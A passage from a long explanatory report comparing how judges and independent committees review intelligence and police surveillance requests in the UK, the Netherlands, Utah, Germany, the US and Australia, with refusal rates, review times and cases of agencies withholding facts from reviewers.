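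The falsehood came out because the journalist had taken part in the conversation and could contradict MI5's sworn account. A Judicial Commissioner reading a warrant application has no such witness and depends on MI5's candour.

### What the judge adds to the minister

The number of interception warrants offers a rough before-and-after test. IPCO reports 2,795 for 2014 and 3,058 for 2024, with about 3,000 to 4,600 in each year between. If judges had blocked many requests that ministers used to accept, the number should have dropped after 2018 unless demand was growing, but it did not collapse. The test is weak because one warrant can cover a whole group of people, but it gives no support to the idea that requiring a judge's approval greatly reduced interception.

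Ministers can still approve some operations without a judge, under an older law. In 2024 they issued 436 warrants for the intelligence agencies to interfere with property or radio signals, and 92 authorisations for acts abroad. During an inspection of the Foreign Office in November 2023, the Commissioner's staff asked to see documents mentioned in some of the applications for acts abroad. The Foreign Secretary refused in July 2024, saying they fell outside the Commissioner's remit. No public authority had refused him a document before. Leveson, the Commissioner, sent a formal demand to the next Foreign Secretary and received the papers in September. A judge with a veto would have had a quicker remedy, because he could have withheld approval until he had read them.

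The best evidence that the double lock holds agencies back is their complaints about it. By 2023 they were arguing that the rules for bulk personal datasets made it too slow and laborious to use even ordinary public data, for example to train software. Anderson reviewed the Act that year. He accepted the complaint for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, but left the double lock in place for more sensitive ones. Parliament adopted the change in 2024. A judge can now approve a category in advance, and an agency can add datasets that fit it without returning to the judge each time. The old rules evidently hindered the agencies, but this may have been because of paperwork and delay rather than fear that a judge would say no.

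Critics doubt that better approval would be enough. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) argues that the Act leaves serious gaps in its rules on the agencies' AI, which they probably use to summarise, translate and search the data they hold. A warrant application describes what an agency wants to collect, but a judge will find it harder to assess in advance what the agency's software will later infer from the data.

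The second approval has probably changed few individual warrants. It has had more effect on what agencies must tell the judges, as in the dispute over American data, and it gave the Commissioner a way to press MI5 to repair its systems. Judges without inspectors could have done little of this, because they would have had only the application to read.

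## What happened when a Dutch committee could refuse intelligence requests?

Since May 2018 the Dutch intelligence services have normally needed an independent committee's approval before they hack a computer, tap a phone or intercept an internet cable. In 2025 the committee refused 206 of 4,615 requests, or about one in 22, whereas British judges refuse about one in 550. The services later changed most of the refused requests and got them approved. They were complaining about the committee by its second year, and in 2024 a temporary law moved some of its checks to another body.

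### How the committee works

The committee is known as the TIB, after its Dutch name, Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden. Before the civilian intelligence service can hack a suspect's phone, for example, the interior minister must give permission. The defence minister does the same for the military service. The committee then rules on whether the minister gave permission lawfully, and if not, the permission lapses. Only a court in The Hague can approve surveillance of a journalist or a lawyer.

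An operation must be necessary, proportionate and aimed as narrowly as possible, and the service must use the least intrusive method that would work. Its request must contain everything the law requires. TIB's first annual report, *Jaarverslag 2018/2019*, explains how the committee would review a case of far-right extremism, for example. It asks what shows that the particular person holds extreme views and poses a threat, but not whether far-right extremism deserves the service's attention. Most permissions last three months, and a service that wants a renewal must report what the surveillance has produced. If the suspect's partner turns out to be using the tapped phone, the committee may not let the tap continue.

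At least two of the committee's three members must have six years' experience as judges, and the third is a technical expert. In 2025 the committee had 17 people and a budget of €2.15 million, or about €466 per request. It ruled on about 89 requests a week, which is about 44 per sitting if it still meets on Wednesdays and Fridays, as it did in 2023. Staff study the requests beforehand and many must be renewals, but the members cannot spend long on an ordinary one.

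The members see only what the services send them. Unlike the inspectors who check operations later, they cannot search the services' computers. TIB explained that they also do not look things up in public sources, because their searches could reveal what the services are investigating. They can ask the services questions about a request, and did so for about 11% of requests in 2023.

In 2021 the heads of both services admitted that since May 2018 they had exploited unknown vulnerabilities (software flaws that the maker has not discovered) in several hacking operations without saying so in their requests. This is risky because a foreign state that notices such an attack can copy it and use it against Dutch systems. In one case the service had told TIB that it did not yet know how it would break in, when it did know. TIB concluded that it would not have approved that operation had it known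 the facts. Its technical expert did not prevent this, because nobody had told him about the risk.

The committee caught some errors by asking questions. That year it refused three requests after learning that the civilian service had included false information and presented it as its own research. The committee found no sign that anyone had misled it deliberately.

### Refusals from 2018 to 2025

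| Period | Requests | Refused, civilian service | Refused, military service | Refused, both services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 to March 2019 | 2,159 | 4.5% | 5.8% | Between 4.5% and 5.8% |
| April 2019 to March 2020 | 2,355 | 1.7% | 3.1% | Between 1.7% and 3.1% |
| April to December 2020 | 2,784 in all of 2020 | 1.9% | 8.1% | Between 1.9% and 8.1% |
| 2021 | 3,071 | 3.3% | 7.1% | 3.9% (119) |
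| 2022 | 2,902 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 2.3% (67) |
| 2023 | 3,383 | 4.0% | 6.3% | 4.4% (148) |
| 2024 | 4,445 | Not given | Not given | 3.6% (159) |
| 2025 | 4,615 | Not given | Not given | 4.5% (206) |

The committee refused 5.5% of the civilian service's requests in the first five months and 4.5% over the first eleven. The rate then fell to 1.7% in the year to March 2020, according to TIB's *Jaarverslag 2019/2020* (2020). A fall is to be expected as applicants adjust to a strict new reviewer. The committee attributed the early fall partly to better-argued requests and fewer avoidable mistakes, and ministers agreed that its scrutiny had improved the requests. The military service's refusal rate changed less steadily, and its first-year figure is inflated because the service split one refused operation into several requests.

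The overall refusal rate has since risen again, and TIB blamed the 2025 increase partly on carelessness. More than a quarter of the refusals for the civilian service and about 15% of those for the military service were avoidable, for example because the request left out a required fact or safeguard. TIB linked this to the civilian service's decision to do less internal legal checking.

Other refusals concerned the substance of the request, and in both 2024 and 2025 more than half of them were at least partly about proportionality. The services often wanted to use their powers on "non-targets", people or companies under no suspicion who might hold information about someone who is. In 2023 the committee warned that from December it would generally refuse such requests if the services had not properly weighed the intrusion. That warning may help explain why proportionality, a declining ground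 for refusal in 2023, became the main one in 2024.

Dutch law inflates the refusal rate by requiring the committee to accept or refuse each request as a whole, whereas the American court can remove one phone line from an order and approve the rest. In 2023 the committee considered a request to sample several channels on an internet cable, found good grounds for some of them, and had to refuse the whole request. If a service then returns with a narrower request, the outcome resembles what American officials count as a modification or a partial refusal.

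The committee later approved changed versions of about 67% of the requests it refused in 2021 and about 70% of those it refused in 2025. The share for 2023 is uncertain. The committee put it at half in its summary, but its detailed account implies about a quarter, since the services resubmitted roughly half of the refused requests and the committee approved roughly half of those. Some changes reduced the surveillance, while others may only have supplied a missing explanation.

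In 2025 the services never got approval for about 60 requests, or 1.3% of the total, either because they gave up after a refusal or because the committee also refused the new version. The American court has refused a similar share, 1.4%, in full since 2015.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. In 2019 the ministers classified the number of requests from each service. They later had the committee black out passages on bulk interception and strategic hacking in its report for 2021, while a bill to extend those powers was open for public consultation. In Leiden University's *Constant Hijzen in the Volkskrant about the Dutch Review Committee*, Hijzen, an intelligence scholar, said outsiders could not judge how things were going. He thought one of the committee's most useful contributions was to make the services pause and justify their choice of method.

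### What the refusals changed

In its best-known refusal, the committee rejected a plan to hack a company and copy data on millions of its customers. It disclosed the refusal in April 2019 without naming the company or the service that made the request (DutchNews.nl, *Security service monitor rejects bulk hack request involving millions of names*, 2019). The service had not shown a need great enough to justify taking so many people's data, and it could have requested the data person by person.

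The longest dispute was over internet cables. The law that created the committee also let the services intercept cable traffic in bulk, including the traffic of people under no suspicion. The committee refused the first requests, made in late 2018, as disproportionate and too broad. The services made narrower requests in 2019, which the committee approved with conditions. In June 2021 they asked to intercept six to eight times as much traffic as in an earlier request, with fewer safeguards, and the committee refused again. That December it let them sample a cable to find out whether the traffic would be useful, but not intercept traffic for intelligence. They began intercepting for intelligence only in 2023, five years after the law took effect.

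Sometimes the committee dropped an objection even though the operation had become no less intrusive. In 2023 it refused requests to sample cable traffic because the services would probably capture traffic between people in the Netherlands, which ministers had promised in 2018 would not happen, and because the services planned to share some data with a foreign service without explaining how much. That autumn the services submitted new requests that ruled out sharing. On domestic traffic, the only change was that the minister had qualified the 2018 promise in a note to parliament. The committee then approved the requests.

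Hacking requests provide better evidence of anticipatory compliance. Early in 2023 the services began describing the technical risks of a hack in standard wording that referred to their usual method without explaining it. The committee refused several requests because it could not judge whether the hack might crash a system or help someone else break in. The services then adopted a new format for describing these risks, and from the second quarter onwards the committee refused no hacking requests for this reason.

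In 2024 the civilian intelligence service argued that its general power to analyse data allowed it to run a neural network on intercepted cable traffic without the committee's approval. The committee ruled that approval was required and refused the request.

The committee has made the services narrow or better justify some operations, but the number of requests has still grown. It ruled on 2,320 in 2019 and almost twice as many in 2025.

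### Withdrawals and emergencies

Ministers withdrew 18 requests in 2021, 14 in 2022 and 12 in 2023. Most of the 2021 withdrawals followed questions from the committee, which suspected that more than one had prevented a refusal. In one case, a service wanted to continue monitoring an organisation and had added several people to the list of members. When the committee asked why they belonged there, the minister conceded that they did not and withdrew the request. But there were too few withdrawals to change the refusal rate much. Counting all 18 as refusals would raise the 2021 rate only from 3.9% to 4.4%.

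In an emergency the minister can give permission orally and the service can start at once. The committee rules afterwards, and if it finds the operation unlawful, the service must destroy what it collected. The services used this procedure 111 times in 2021, 199 in 2024 and about 134 in 2025. In July 2024 the committee and the inspectors complained to the interior minister about delays. In more than half of the cases, the civilian service had taken over ten days to submit the oral permission in writing.

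TIB found that the services had wrongly claimed urgency in 14 cases in 2024. It usually only records such a breach, but in one case it made the civilian service destroy the data. The service had withdrawn a request after the committee questioned its legal authority, then filed it again much later as an emergency, giving reasons that did not match what the committee already knew.

### The services' complaints and the temporary law

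In November 2019 the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that the intelligence services were complaining about the committee. A member of parliament then asked the government whether the services thought the committee pressed for technical details too often (Tweede Kamer, 2019).

An official evaluation in January 2021 praised the committee but proposed that it consider only how the services collect data, not what they plan to do with it. The committee objected. Suppose a service hacks a telephone company with millions of customers to follow a few suspects. Whether that is proportionate depends partly on whether the service deletes everyone else's data. The committee argued that if it could not consider this, it would have to refuse more requests or become a rubber stamp.

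The case for more flexibility was still reasonable. Hackers working for foreign states often use rented servers, and the committee itself had noted that anyone can rent one anywhere in the world with a few clicks. By the time a service has a minister's permission and then a ruling, which usually takes up to a week, the attacker may already have moved. Cables posed a circular problem because the services had to explain why a cable's traffic would be useful before they had looked at it. For five years, they could barely use the power over cables that Parliament had given them.

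The Temporary Act, in force since July 2024, covers investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. Once the services have approval for a hack, they can extend it to other servers the target uses without a new ruling, even if innocent people also use those servers. They also no longer have to aim their first exploration of a cable as narrowly as possible. The CTIVD, the separate body that inspects operations, now has binding powers to supervise such steps during and after the operation. The Act did extend the committee's prior review to one area, the real-time tracking of whom people call and where they are, which the heads of the services used to authorise themselves.

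The bill also dropped the specific duty to describe a hack's technical risks. Assessing those risks was the part of the review that most needed technical expertise. Bert Hubert, then the committee's technical member, resigned in 2022 over the planned law.

The services used the Act for 70 requests in 2025, or 1.5% of the total, and the committee refused three of them. It refused one because the military service had left out known technical risks. The service no longer had a specific duty to describe such risks, but the committee held that it could not judge proportionality if they were left out.

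Another of the three refusals led to the first appeal. The Act lets ministers challenge a refusal before the Council of State, the highest court for such cases. In May 2025 the Council annulled this one because the committee had misunderstood how broad the operation would be and how the service would reduce the data. As in the United States, only the government can appeal. The committee now writes longer rulings in case of an appeal, and this has delayed some of the operations that the Act was supposed to speed up.

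The committee has also taken steps to keep an operation running. In 2025 a service applied under the Act to renew a years-long operation, and the committee expected to have to refuse. Because an interruption might harm national security, the committee suggested that the service also apply under the older law, and immediately approved that request. It then refused the request under the Act, but the operation continued under the older law.

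The ministers reviewed the Act's early results in a letter to parliament, *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), and were optimistic. The committee thought it was too early to tell. The services tapped cables at more points in 2025 and collected more data, but the committee still saw too little relevant information to justify the intrusion. Some investigations yielded about as much as a targeted hack, and the committee accepts that cable interception can be useful.

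### What inspectors found afterwards

The committee rules on a plan, and the CTIVD checks what the services then do. Its inspectors can search the services' systems. Under the 2017 law, the services had at most 18 months to decide which data were relevant and delete the rest. The CTIVD examined bulk hacks from May 2018 to October 2019 and found that the services had declared whole datasets relevant, which allowed them to keep everything. In 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the CTIVD ordered the services to destroy five datasets. In 2026 it reported that the services had kept bulk data too long and given too many staff access to it.

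The committee could not have seen these failures in a request. It has tried to prevent them by demanding promises. By 2023 it approved the collection of bulk data only if the service promised to sort the data in a way the CTIVD considered lawful. But that year it also approved a long-running hack whose data the service planned to leave unsorted for at least 18 months. The committee thought this broke the rule that services must sort data as soon as possible, but considered the timing a matter for the CTIVD. Meanwhile, the ministers and the CTIVD agreed to stop applying the 18-month limit before parliament had changed it. The new rules let the services ask their minister each year for more time to keep bulk data.

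In May 2026, senators in the Dutch upper house asked the government how likely the various risks of bulk data were and how safely the intelligence services stored it (Eerste Kamer, 2026). They referred to a case in which an employee of the national counterterrorism coordinator was suspected of passing state secrets to a foreign intelligence service. Because of such cases, it matters how many people have access to bulk data.

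The government is preparing a new law to replace the 2017 one and expects it to take effect in the summer of 2028. The committee and the CTIVD want to merge into a single body that would approve operations, monitor them and handle complaints, with binding powers throughout. The government appears to have accepted the merger but has not settled the details. When a service asked for a renewal, the merged body would know how the service had handled the data collected so far, but it might be slower to criticise an operation it had approved.

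## How closely do judges read ordinary search and wiretap warrants?

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) found that judges in Utah decided half of all search warrant applications within about three minutes of opening them. The judges approved about 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. Utah's computer system records, to the second, how long a judge spends on each application. Surveillance courts and commissioners publish their decisions, but outsiders cannot see how long a judge spent on a particular file.

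### Three minutes in Utah

A Utah police officer who wants to search a house or a phone logs on to the state's electronic warrant system, picks a template and fills in the facts. The system alerts the judge on call. Review time runs from when the judge opens the application to when the judge approves or denies it. The study covers 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted to nearly 120 judges from March 2017 to January 2020.

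| Outcome | Applications | A tenth took at most | Half took at most | A quarter took at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
| **All** | **33,465** | **0:57** | **3:03** | **5:54** |

*Times in minutes and seconds.*

Judges approved 90% of first submissions and denied 6%, and officers withdrew the other 4%. The figures of 93% and 98% leave out withdrawals. About 70% of the applications that failed the first time later succeeded, much like the refused requests in the Netherlands. One officer submitted the same application seventeen times. Judges never approved about 3% of the applications.

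More than one in ten reviews took a minute or less. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) had already reported on a judge who spent 26 seconds on a nine-page affidavit, the officer's sworn statement, before approving a search of a massage parlour. Court officials offered two innocent explanations for such quick reviews. The judge might have denied the application earlier and be checking only the correction, or an officer might have sent several applications with the same facts.

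De Figueiredo and colleagues tested both explanations. When they left out resubmissions, the median time for an approval rose by only three seconds. When they left out applications that closely resembled another one, it fell by about 11 seconds. They also left out drunk-driving cases, in which officers use a standard form and the evidence disappears as the body breaks down alcohol, and the median rose by 21 seconds. The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the article contained inaccuracies and had problems with its methods.

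Utah's judges are probably not unusual. In a study published in 1985, which the article describes, the median length of 84 warrant proceedings observed in person was two minutes and twelve seconds. Judges were deciding quickly long before they could approve a search from a phone or laptop.

### What reading time can show

In some cases the judge cannot have read the whole application. One Utah judge approved a nighttime no-knock raid in 46 seconds. The affidavit had nearly 2,700 words, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it, while adults usually read non-fiction at about 240.

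For a typical application, the conclusion is less clear. The median affidavit has 979 words, which would take an ordinary reader about four minutes. But much of that is standard wording or a description of the officer's career. The facts of the case take up about 465 words, or two minutes' reading, so a judge who went straight to them could read them properly and still approve the application in 2 minutes 50 seconds. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the approved affidavits, but those judges could still have read the facts, the most important part, carefully.

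Their stronger evidence is that judges did not spend noticeably more time on longer affidavits. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where zero means no linear relationship and one a perfect one. It was just as weak when only the words about the facts were counted. If judges were reading the facts closely, longer accounts of them should have taken more time.

Even this result needs some caution, because a few very long recorded times can hide a real relationship between an application's length and its review time. A judge who opens an application and then goes to dinner leaves the clock running, and the data include reviews of more than 40 hours. When the researchers controlled for the type of case, the judge and the time of day, they found that each extra 600 words added about a minute. That suggests judges do spend longer on longer applications, but only enough to skim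 the extra text.

Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, even though one missing element is enough to reject an application and an approval requires all of them. The researchers infer that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. But part of the gap may be the time spent typing, since a judge has to enter a reason for a denial, while the system fills in most of an approved warrant automatically.

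Search warrants alone do not take up much of a judge's day, so their number may not explain why judges review them so quickly. The busiest district, which includes Salt Lake City, received about 15 applications a day, usually for one judge on call. At three minutes each, they take about 45 minutes, so doubling the time spent on each would add another 45. Interruptions may be a bigger problem, because the same judge also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, and requests can arrive in the middle of the night.

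Judges also get little feedback that might make them slow down. They seldom learn whether a search found what the officer expected, and later challenges to the evidence rarely succeed. In an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, defendants persuaded a court to exclude physical evidence in 0.69% of cases.

Judges who spent more time on each warrant would catch some errors but miss others. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor during a raid on her home. The judge who approved the warrant had reportedly signed five no-knock warrants in twelve minutes. To enter without knocking, police needed to show that Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous or likely to destroy evidence. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, the affidavit contained little or no evidence of either. A careful reader could have noticed this. But investigators later found that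 officers had also lied under oath, and a judge cannot detect a plausible lie just by reading more carefully.

### Strict judges and lenient ones

Utah's judges differ widely. About twenty had a median review time of two minutes or less, and for a few the median was about one minute. In one district the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Some judges approved nearly every application, while others in the same district approved fewer than 80%. Judges with only a few dozen cases can look unusually strict or lenient by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole range.

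These differences suggest that not all the judges are rubber stamps, because judges who signed everything would all have the same approval rate. But they also mean a suspect's protection depends partly on which judge is on duty. Most judges denied at least 4% or 5% of applications, so a judge who denied none probably approved some that others would have denied.

Judges' decisions varied with their careers in unexpected ways. The odds of approval were about 30% lower with former prosecutors than with other judges, although the researchers had expected former prosecutors to be more sympathetic to the police. Former defence lawyers approved warrants about two minutes faster. Judges with a law degree were much less likely to approve warrants than the few without one. These are correlations, and officers do not send applications to judges at random.

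Several officers told the researchers that they often held back an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. If every judge were strict, officers would have to improve weak applications or drop them, but if one judge on the rota is lenient, they can wait for that judge instead. The strict judges' approval rates then rise because they see fewer weak applications, and the lenient judge's rate stays high because that judge approves them. An earlier study of nearly 250 drug warrants in San Diego found that a few judges had approved the vast majority. Officers seeking out lenient judges would produce this pattern, though it may have had other causes.

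### Mistakes in approved warrants

De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 of the approved warrants, chosen at random, and found several with little or no basis for probable cause, which makes the speed of approval matter more. In one case, officers who had found a stolen gun under a car seat wanted DNA samples from two people but did not explain in the affidavit what the DNA would help to prove. In another, an officer had traced illegal images to one internet subscriber and obtained permission to search everyone who lived at the address.

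The researchers then read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The warrant named no owner or address, so as written it covered any phone of that description. The officer had entered the phone's description in the field meant for the place to be searched. The judge approved the warrant in 39 seconds, apparently letting the system copy the officer's words into it.

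The article does not count the flawed warrants in either sample, so it gives no error rate. It does not test whether quick approvals contained more errors than slow ones, and the warrants approved in one minute were about as long as the rest. The researchers could see some of the errors that judges missed but none that judges caught, because they could not obtain any denied applications, which the state agencies do not keep for long.

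After the first newspaper reports, some groups wanted Utah to require judges to explain in writing why they had approved a warrant, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2019). An explanation would at least show that the judge had found the relevant facts. But if the police or prosecutors can draft the explanation, the judge may simply sign it.

### Two German studies of court files

German judges must give written reasons when they order telephone surveillance. Two research teams reported in 2003 on how this requirement worked in practice.

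Otto Backes and Christoph Gusy of Bielefeld University studied case files and interviewed judges, prosecutors and police officers. Their team focused on the reasons given in the orders and on whether the authorities later notified the people they had monitored. Gusy told German television that judges had refused one of more than 500 applications. Backes found that nearly all of more than 500 cases were open to legal challenge, according to a news report that a state legislator cited in Landtag Schleswig-Holstein's *Telefonüberwachungen in Schleswig-Holstein* (2003).

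Together these two results reflect worse on the judges than the refusal rate alone, because if nearly all the orders had legal defects and judges refused only one application, they stopped almost none of the defective ones. But an order can be open to challenge because its stated reasons are inadequate, even when the police had ample evidence. The finding therefore shows that judges were not documenting the review the law required, though it does not establish that nearly all the surveillance was unjustified.

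The second team, at the Max Planck Institute for criminal law in Freiburg, used more evidence. In *Rechtswirklichkeit und Effizienz der Überwachung der Telekommunikation*, Albrecht, Dorsch and Krüpe (2003) analysed 523 case files from 1998, of which 501 contained telephone surveillance orders. The 1,488 orders covered 1,138 suspects and 2,370 lines. The team also sent questionnaires to about 6,000 police officers, prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers, 46% of whom replied, and interviewed 43 experts.

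The team also compared Germany with other countries and concluded that refusals had no practical importance in any of them. Yet the countries used telephone surveillance at very different rates. Italy issued about 76 orders per 100,000 people, Germany 15 and the United States 0.5. Because judges refused almost no requests, refusals cannot explain these differences.

Differences in crime or in the written law did not explain it either. England and Scotland had broad legal grounds for surveillance but used it fairly rarely, while Norway had narrow grounds and used it more. The figures are only roughly comparable because countries count orders differently. Still, they suggest that, before any judge sees an application, police habits, budgets and the work of prosecutors do much to determine how many people a country monitors. Judges may influence those habits, but the comparison cannot show how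 much.

Critics continued to doubt the German system. *Der Richtervorbehalt*, from the German civil liberties group Humanistische Union, argued that judicial approval as practised gave citizens only the impression of more protection. It added that if the courts did not change, the law might as well let prosecutors issue the orders themselves.

### Wiretaps in American criminal cases

American judges refuse an even smaller share of criminal wiretap requests than Utah judges do of search warrant requests. Conor Clarke's figures for 1968 to 2012 imply about 35 refusals among 50,419 requests. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2005* lists one refusal that year, and The Washington Times (2016) reported none among 4,148 requests in 2015. Federal law requires the office to count denied applications as well as granted ones. Its summary of the latest figures, in *Wiretap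 Report 2025*, gives 1,735 authorised wiretaps but does not mention refusals.

Judges also seem to shorten very few orders. The law limits a first wiretap order to 30 days, and the average length in both 2024 and 2025 was 30 days. If judges often cut the period to two weeks, the average would be visibly lower. Extensions also averaged 30 days. One wiretap in Queens, New York, ran for 683 days after 24 extensions, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2024*. Judges may still narrow orders in ways that would not show up in the average length, such as by removing a phone line.

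The best defence of this record is that weak requests drop out before they reach a judge. A federal agent needs approval from a senior Justice Department official before applying for a wiretap, and a state investigator needs a chief prosecutor's. The application must explain why ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or are too dangerous. Wiretaps are also expensive, with installation and monitoring costing an average of $92,963 each in 2025, although the cost reports are not always reliable (those from Suffolk, New York, put its wiretaps in 2023 at $4.5 billion). This expense gives agencies good reason to choose their cases carefully.

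In Utah, an officer can apply for a search warrant by filling in a form, often without a prosecutor's help, and judges deny about 6% of first submissions. Judges refuse about 0.07% of wiretap applications, although the legal test is stricter. This difference is consistent with judges seeing more weak cases when applications take less effort. The comparison is imperfect because Utah's system records every failed attempt, while the wiretap statistics may omit drafts that a judge discouraged before the formal application.

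Under the filtering argument, most of the credit belongs to prosecutors and budgets. Judges deserve some of it if prosecutors are strict because they fear a refusal or a later challenge in court. A possible challenge at trial gives prosecutors a reason to be careful even if the judge who signs the order is not.

Recent changes in the number of wiretaps also point to decisions inside the agencies. Federal authorisations fell by 32% in 2025, and two agencies explained their own declines without mentioning stricter judges. The Drug Enforcement Administration's authorisations fell from 1,157 to 416, which it attributed to having cleared a backlog the year before. Wiretaps by the Homeland Security Department's investigations office fell from 133 to 23, which it attributed to government shutdowns, new priorities and staff losses.

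### Does it help to have someone argue the other side?

In all these systems the judge normally hears only from the applicant, but a Danish court appoints a lawyer to argue for the target before it decides on telephone surveillance. The target does not know about the hearing. Albrecht and colleagues singled out this arrangement, but made no exception for Denmark when they wrote that refusals had no practical importance.

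Two Australian states have a Public Interest Monitor, an independent lawyer who can question applications for intrusive surveillance. Queensland created the office in the late 1990s and Victoria followed in 2013. In Victoria, police usually ask the Supreme Court for permission to use a surveillance device, and the Monitor may make submissions to the judge, according to Integrity Oversight Victoria's *Surveillance Devices Report No 2 for 2023-24* (2025). The Monitor represents the public interest and is not the target's lawyer.

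A Monitor ought to help with some of the problems in Utah, because a second person would have to read the application and look for weaknesses. A judge who might otherwise approve a phone search in 39 seconds would have to deal with the objection that the warrant names no owner. As with any reviewer, much of the effect would come before the hearing and would not show up as refusals.

Refusal rates also vary for reasons unrelated to a Monitor. Federal law provides no Monitor for surveillance device warrants, yet refusals of these warrants rose from one in 2022–23 to 12 in 2023–24, according to figures from the government's annual report in barnoldlaw (2024), *Bugs*. Judges and other authorised officials issued 682 warrants in the first year and 636 in the second, so the refusal rate rose from 0.1% to 1.9%. Chance would rarely produce such a jump if the decisions were independent, though several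 refusals may have come from one investigation. A higher rate in Victoria or Queensland in a single year would therefore be weak evidence that the Monitor caused it.

To isolate the Monitor's effect, researchers would need to compare similar applications with and without a Monitor, and count the changes police made in response to the Monitor's questions. Queensland already requires some of this detail. An agency's annual report there, *Surveillance Device Warrants*, must state how many extensions and variations were refused and, where known, why.

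A case in Victoria shows that a Monitor can miss facts that police do not tell the judge. Integrity Oversight Victoria's *Permanent installation of listening devices in prisons* (2025) examined 99 warrants from 2008 to 2024 for listening devices in the state's prisons. Police had left some of these devices in place since at least 2000 and switched them on when they had a warrant. According to Mondaq's *Victoria Police illegally installed permanent listening devices in prisons*, police did not tell the judges that the devices were permanent, and the Monitor did not know either.

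The Monitor could question these applications but had no reason to ask whether a device was already installed. As with the FBI's omissions and MI5's assurances, the applicant knew something that the reviewers did not, and having the Monitor there to oppose the application did not reveal it.

Victoria Police said it had acted in good faith, and stopped using the devices as soon as it learned that they were unlawful. It accepted all the watchdog's recommendations, including one to look for ways to describe its methods and new technology more openly to judges. It also wants the law changed retrospectively, Mondaq reports, and is still working out how it used the recordings so that it can disclose that use.

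## Is review stricter when it covers a whole programme?

Under Section 702 of FISA, the FISC approves surveillance for up to a year at a time and never rules on individual targets. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists about 349,823 targets in 2025 and three court orders on the programme, one of which was a refusal. Judges have repeatedly made the government rewrite the rules of such programmes. Because nobody had told them about violations, they have also renewed rules that agencies had been breaking for years.

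### One approval, hundreds of thousands of targets

Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a warrant. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sign certifications, each covering a category of intelligence such as terrorism or foreign governments. They also submit rules for choosing targets, searching the collected messages, and keeping and sharing them. A judge checks that the certifications are complete and that the rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. If the judge finds a defect, the government must correct it within 30 days or stop the collection.

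An NSA analyst who wants to read a foreign official's email must first write down why the official is probably a foreigner outside the United States and likely to have information in an approved category. The NSA can then collect the messages. Justice Department lawyers review every choice of target afterwards, but no judge does. Only 606 people were targets of individual FISA orders, which a judge must approve, in 2025.

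The official may correspond with Americans, whose messages the NSA then collects too. An FBI agent can later search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. The agent must write down specific facts suggesting that the search is likely to find foreign intelligence and, except in emergencies, get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. These searches have caused most of the court's recent disputes with the FBI.

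A renewal also differs from a warrant application because the old certification stays in force if the government applies in time and the judge has not ruled when it expires. The government can keep collecting while it appeals a refusal. A slow or hostile judge therefore does not automatically stop the programme, whereas an FBI agent who wants a new wiretap has to wait for an order.

### What the court learned from 2009 to 2019

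The first major clash concerned a different programme, under which the court had let the NSA collect Americans' telephone records in bulk since May 2006. The records showed who called whom and when. Analysts could look up a number only if they had reasonable suspicion that it was linked to a terrorist group. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been automatically comparing new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met that test.

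Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March 2009 that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He let the NSA keep collecting the records but temporarily replaced programme approval with case-by-case approval for searches. Until September, the NSA needed the court's permission for each number it looked up, except when lives were in immediate danger.

In May 2011 the government disclosed that the NSA was collecting some internet messages in bundles under Section 702. A bundle containing one relevant message could also contain messages between people inside the United States, which the NSA was not supposed to collect. At the court's prompting, the NSA examined a sample of about 50,000 items. The results suggested that it was collecting as many as 56,000 purely domestic messages a year.

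That October, Judge John Bates found that the rules for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He noted that the government had now disclosed three substantial misrepresentations about major collection programmes in less than three years. The NSA agreed to isolate the riskiest bundles and to keep data from this type of collection for two years instead of five. Bates approved the new rules in November.

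Analysts later broke another of the NSA's safeguards, a ban on searching this data for information about Americans. In October 2016 the government told the court that analysts had done this far more often than it had previously disclosed, and Judge Rosemary Collyer criticised the NSA's "lack of candor". She did not approve the renewal until April 2017, after the NSA had stopped collecting messages that mentioned a target but were not to or from one. This is the clearest case in which the court's review reduced what the government collected, rather than changing how it handled the data.

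The next dispute was about the FBI, which in 2017 had searched the data using more than 70,000 identifiers belonging to people with access to FBI buildings. In 2018 Judge James Boasberg rejected the FBI's rules on two grounds. One was that the FBI had made large searches like this without suspicion, as Blakeway-Phillips (2025) notes in a case summary for the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The other was that the FBI proposed to log its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans, although Congress had just required a record of those.

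The government appealed, and in July 2019 the Court of Review upheld Boasberg's decision on record-keeping and left the constitutional question open. The FBI then agreed to mark its searches for Americans and to write down a reason before reading the messages those searches found.

These changes did not stop the abuse. FBI staff ran more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They searched for protesters, journalists and crime victims, among others. One search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). The court still renewed the programme in April 2022.

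### How long the violations lasted

| Violation | Under way by | Court knew by |
|---|---|---|
| NSA checked phone records without the required suspicion | May 2006 | January 2009 |
| NSA collected domestic messages in bundles | 2008 | May 2011 |
| NSA analysts ran forbidden searches for Americans | Early 2015 | October 2016 |
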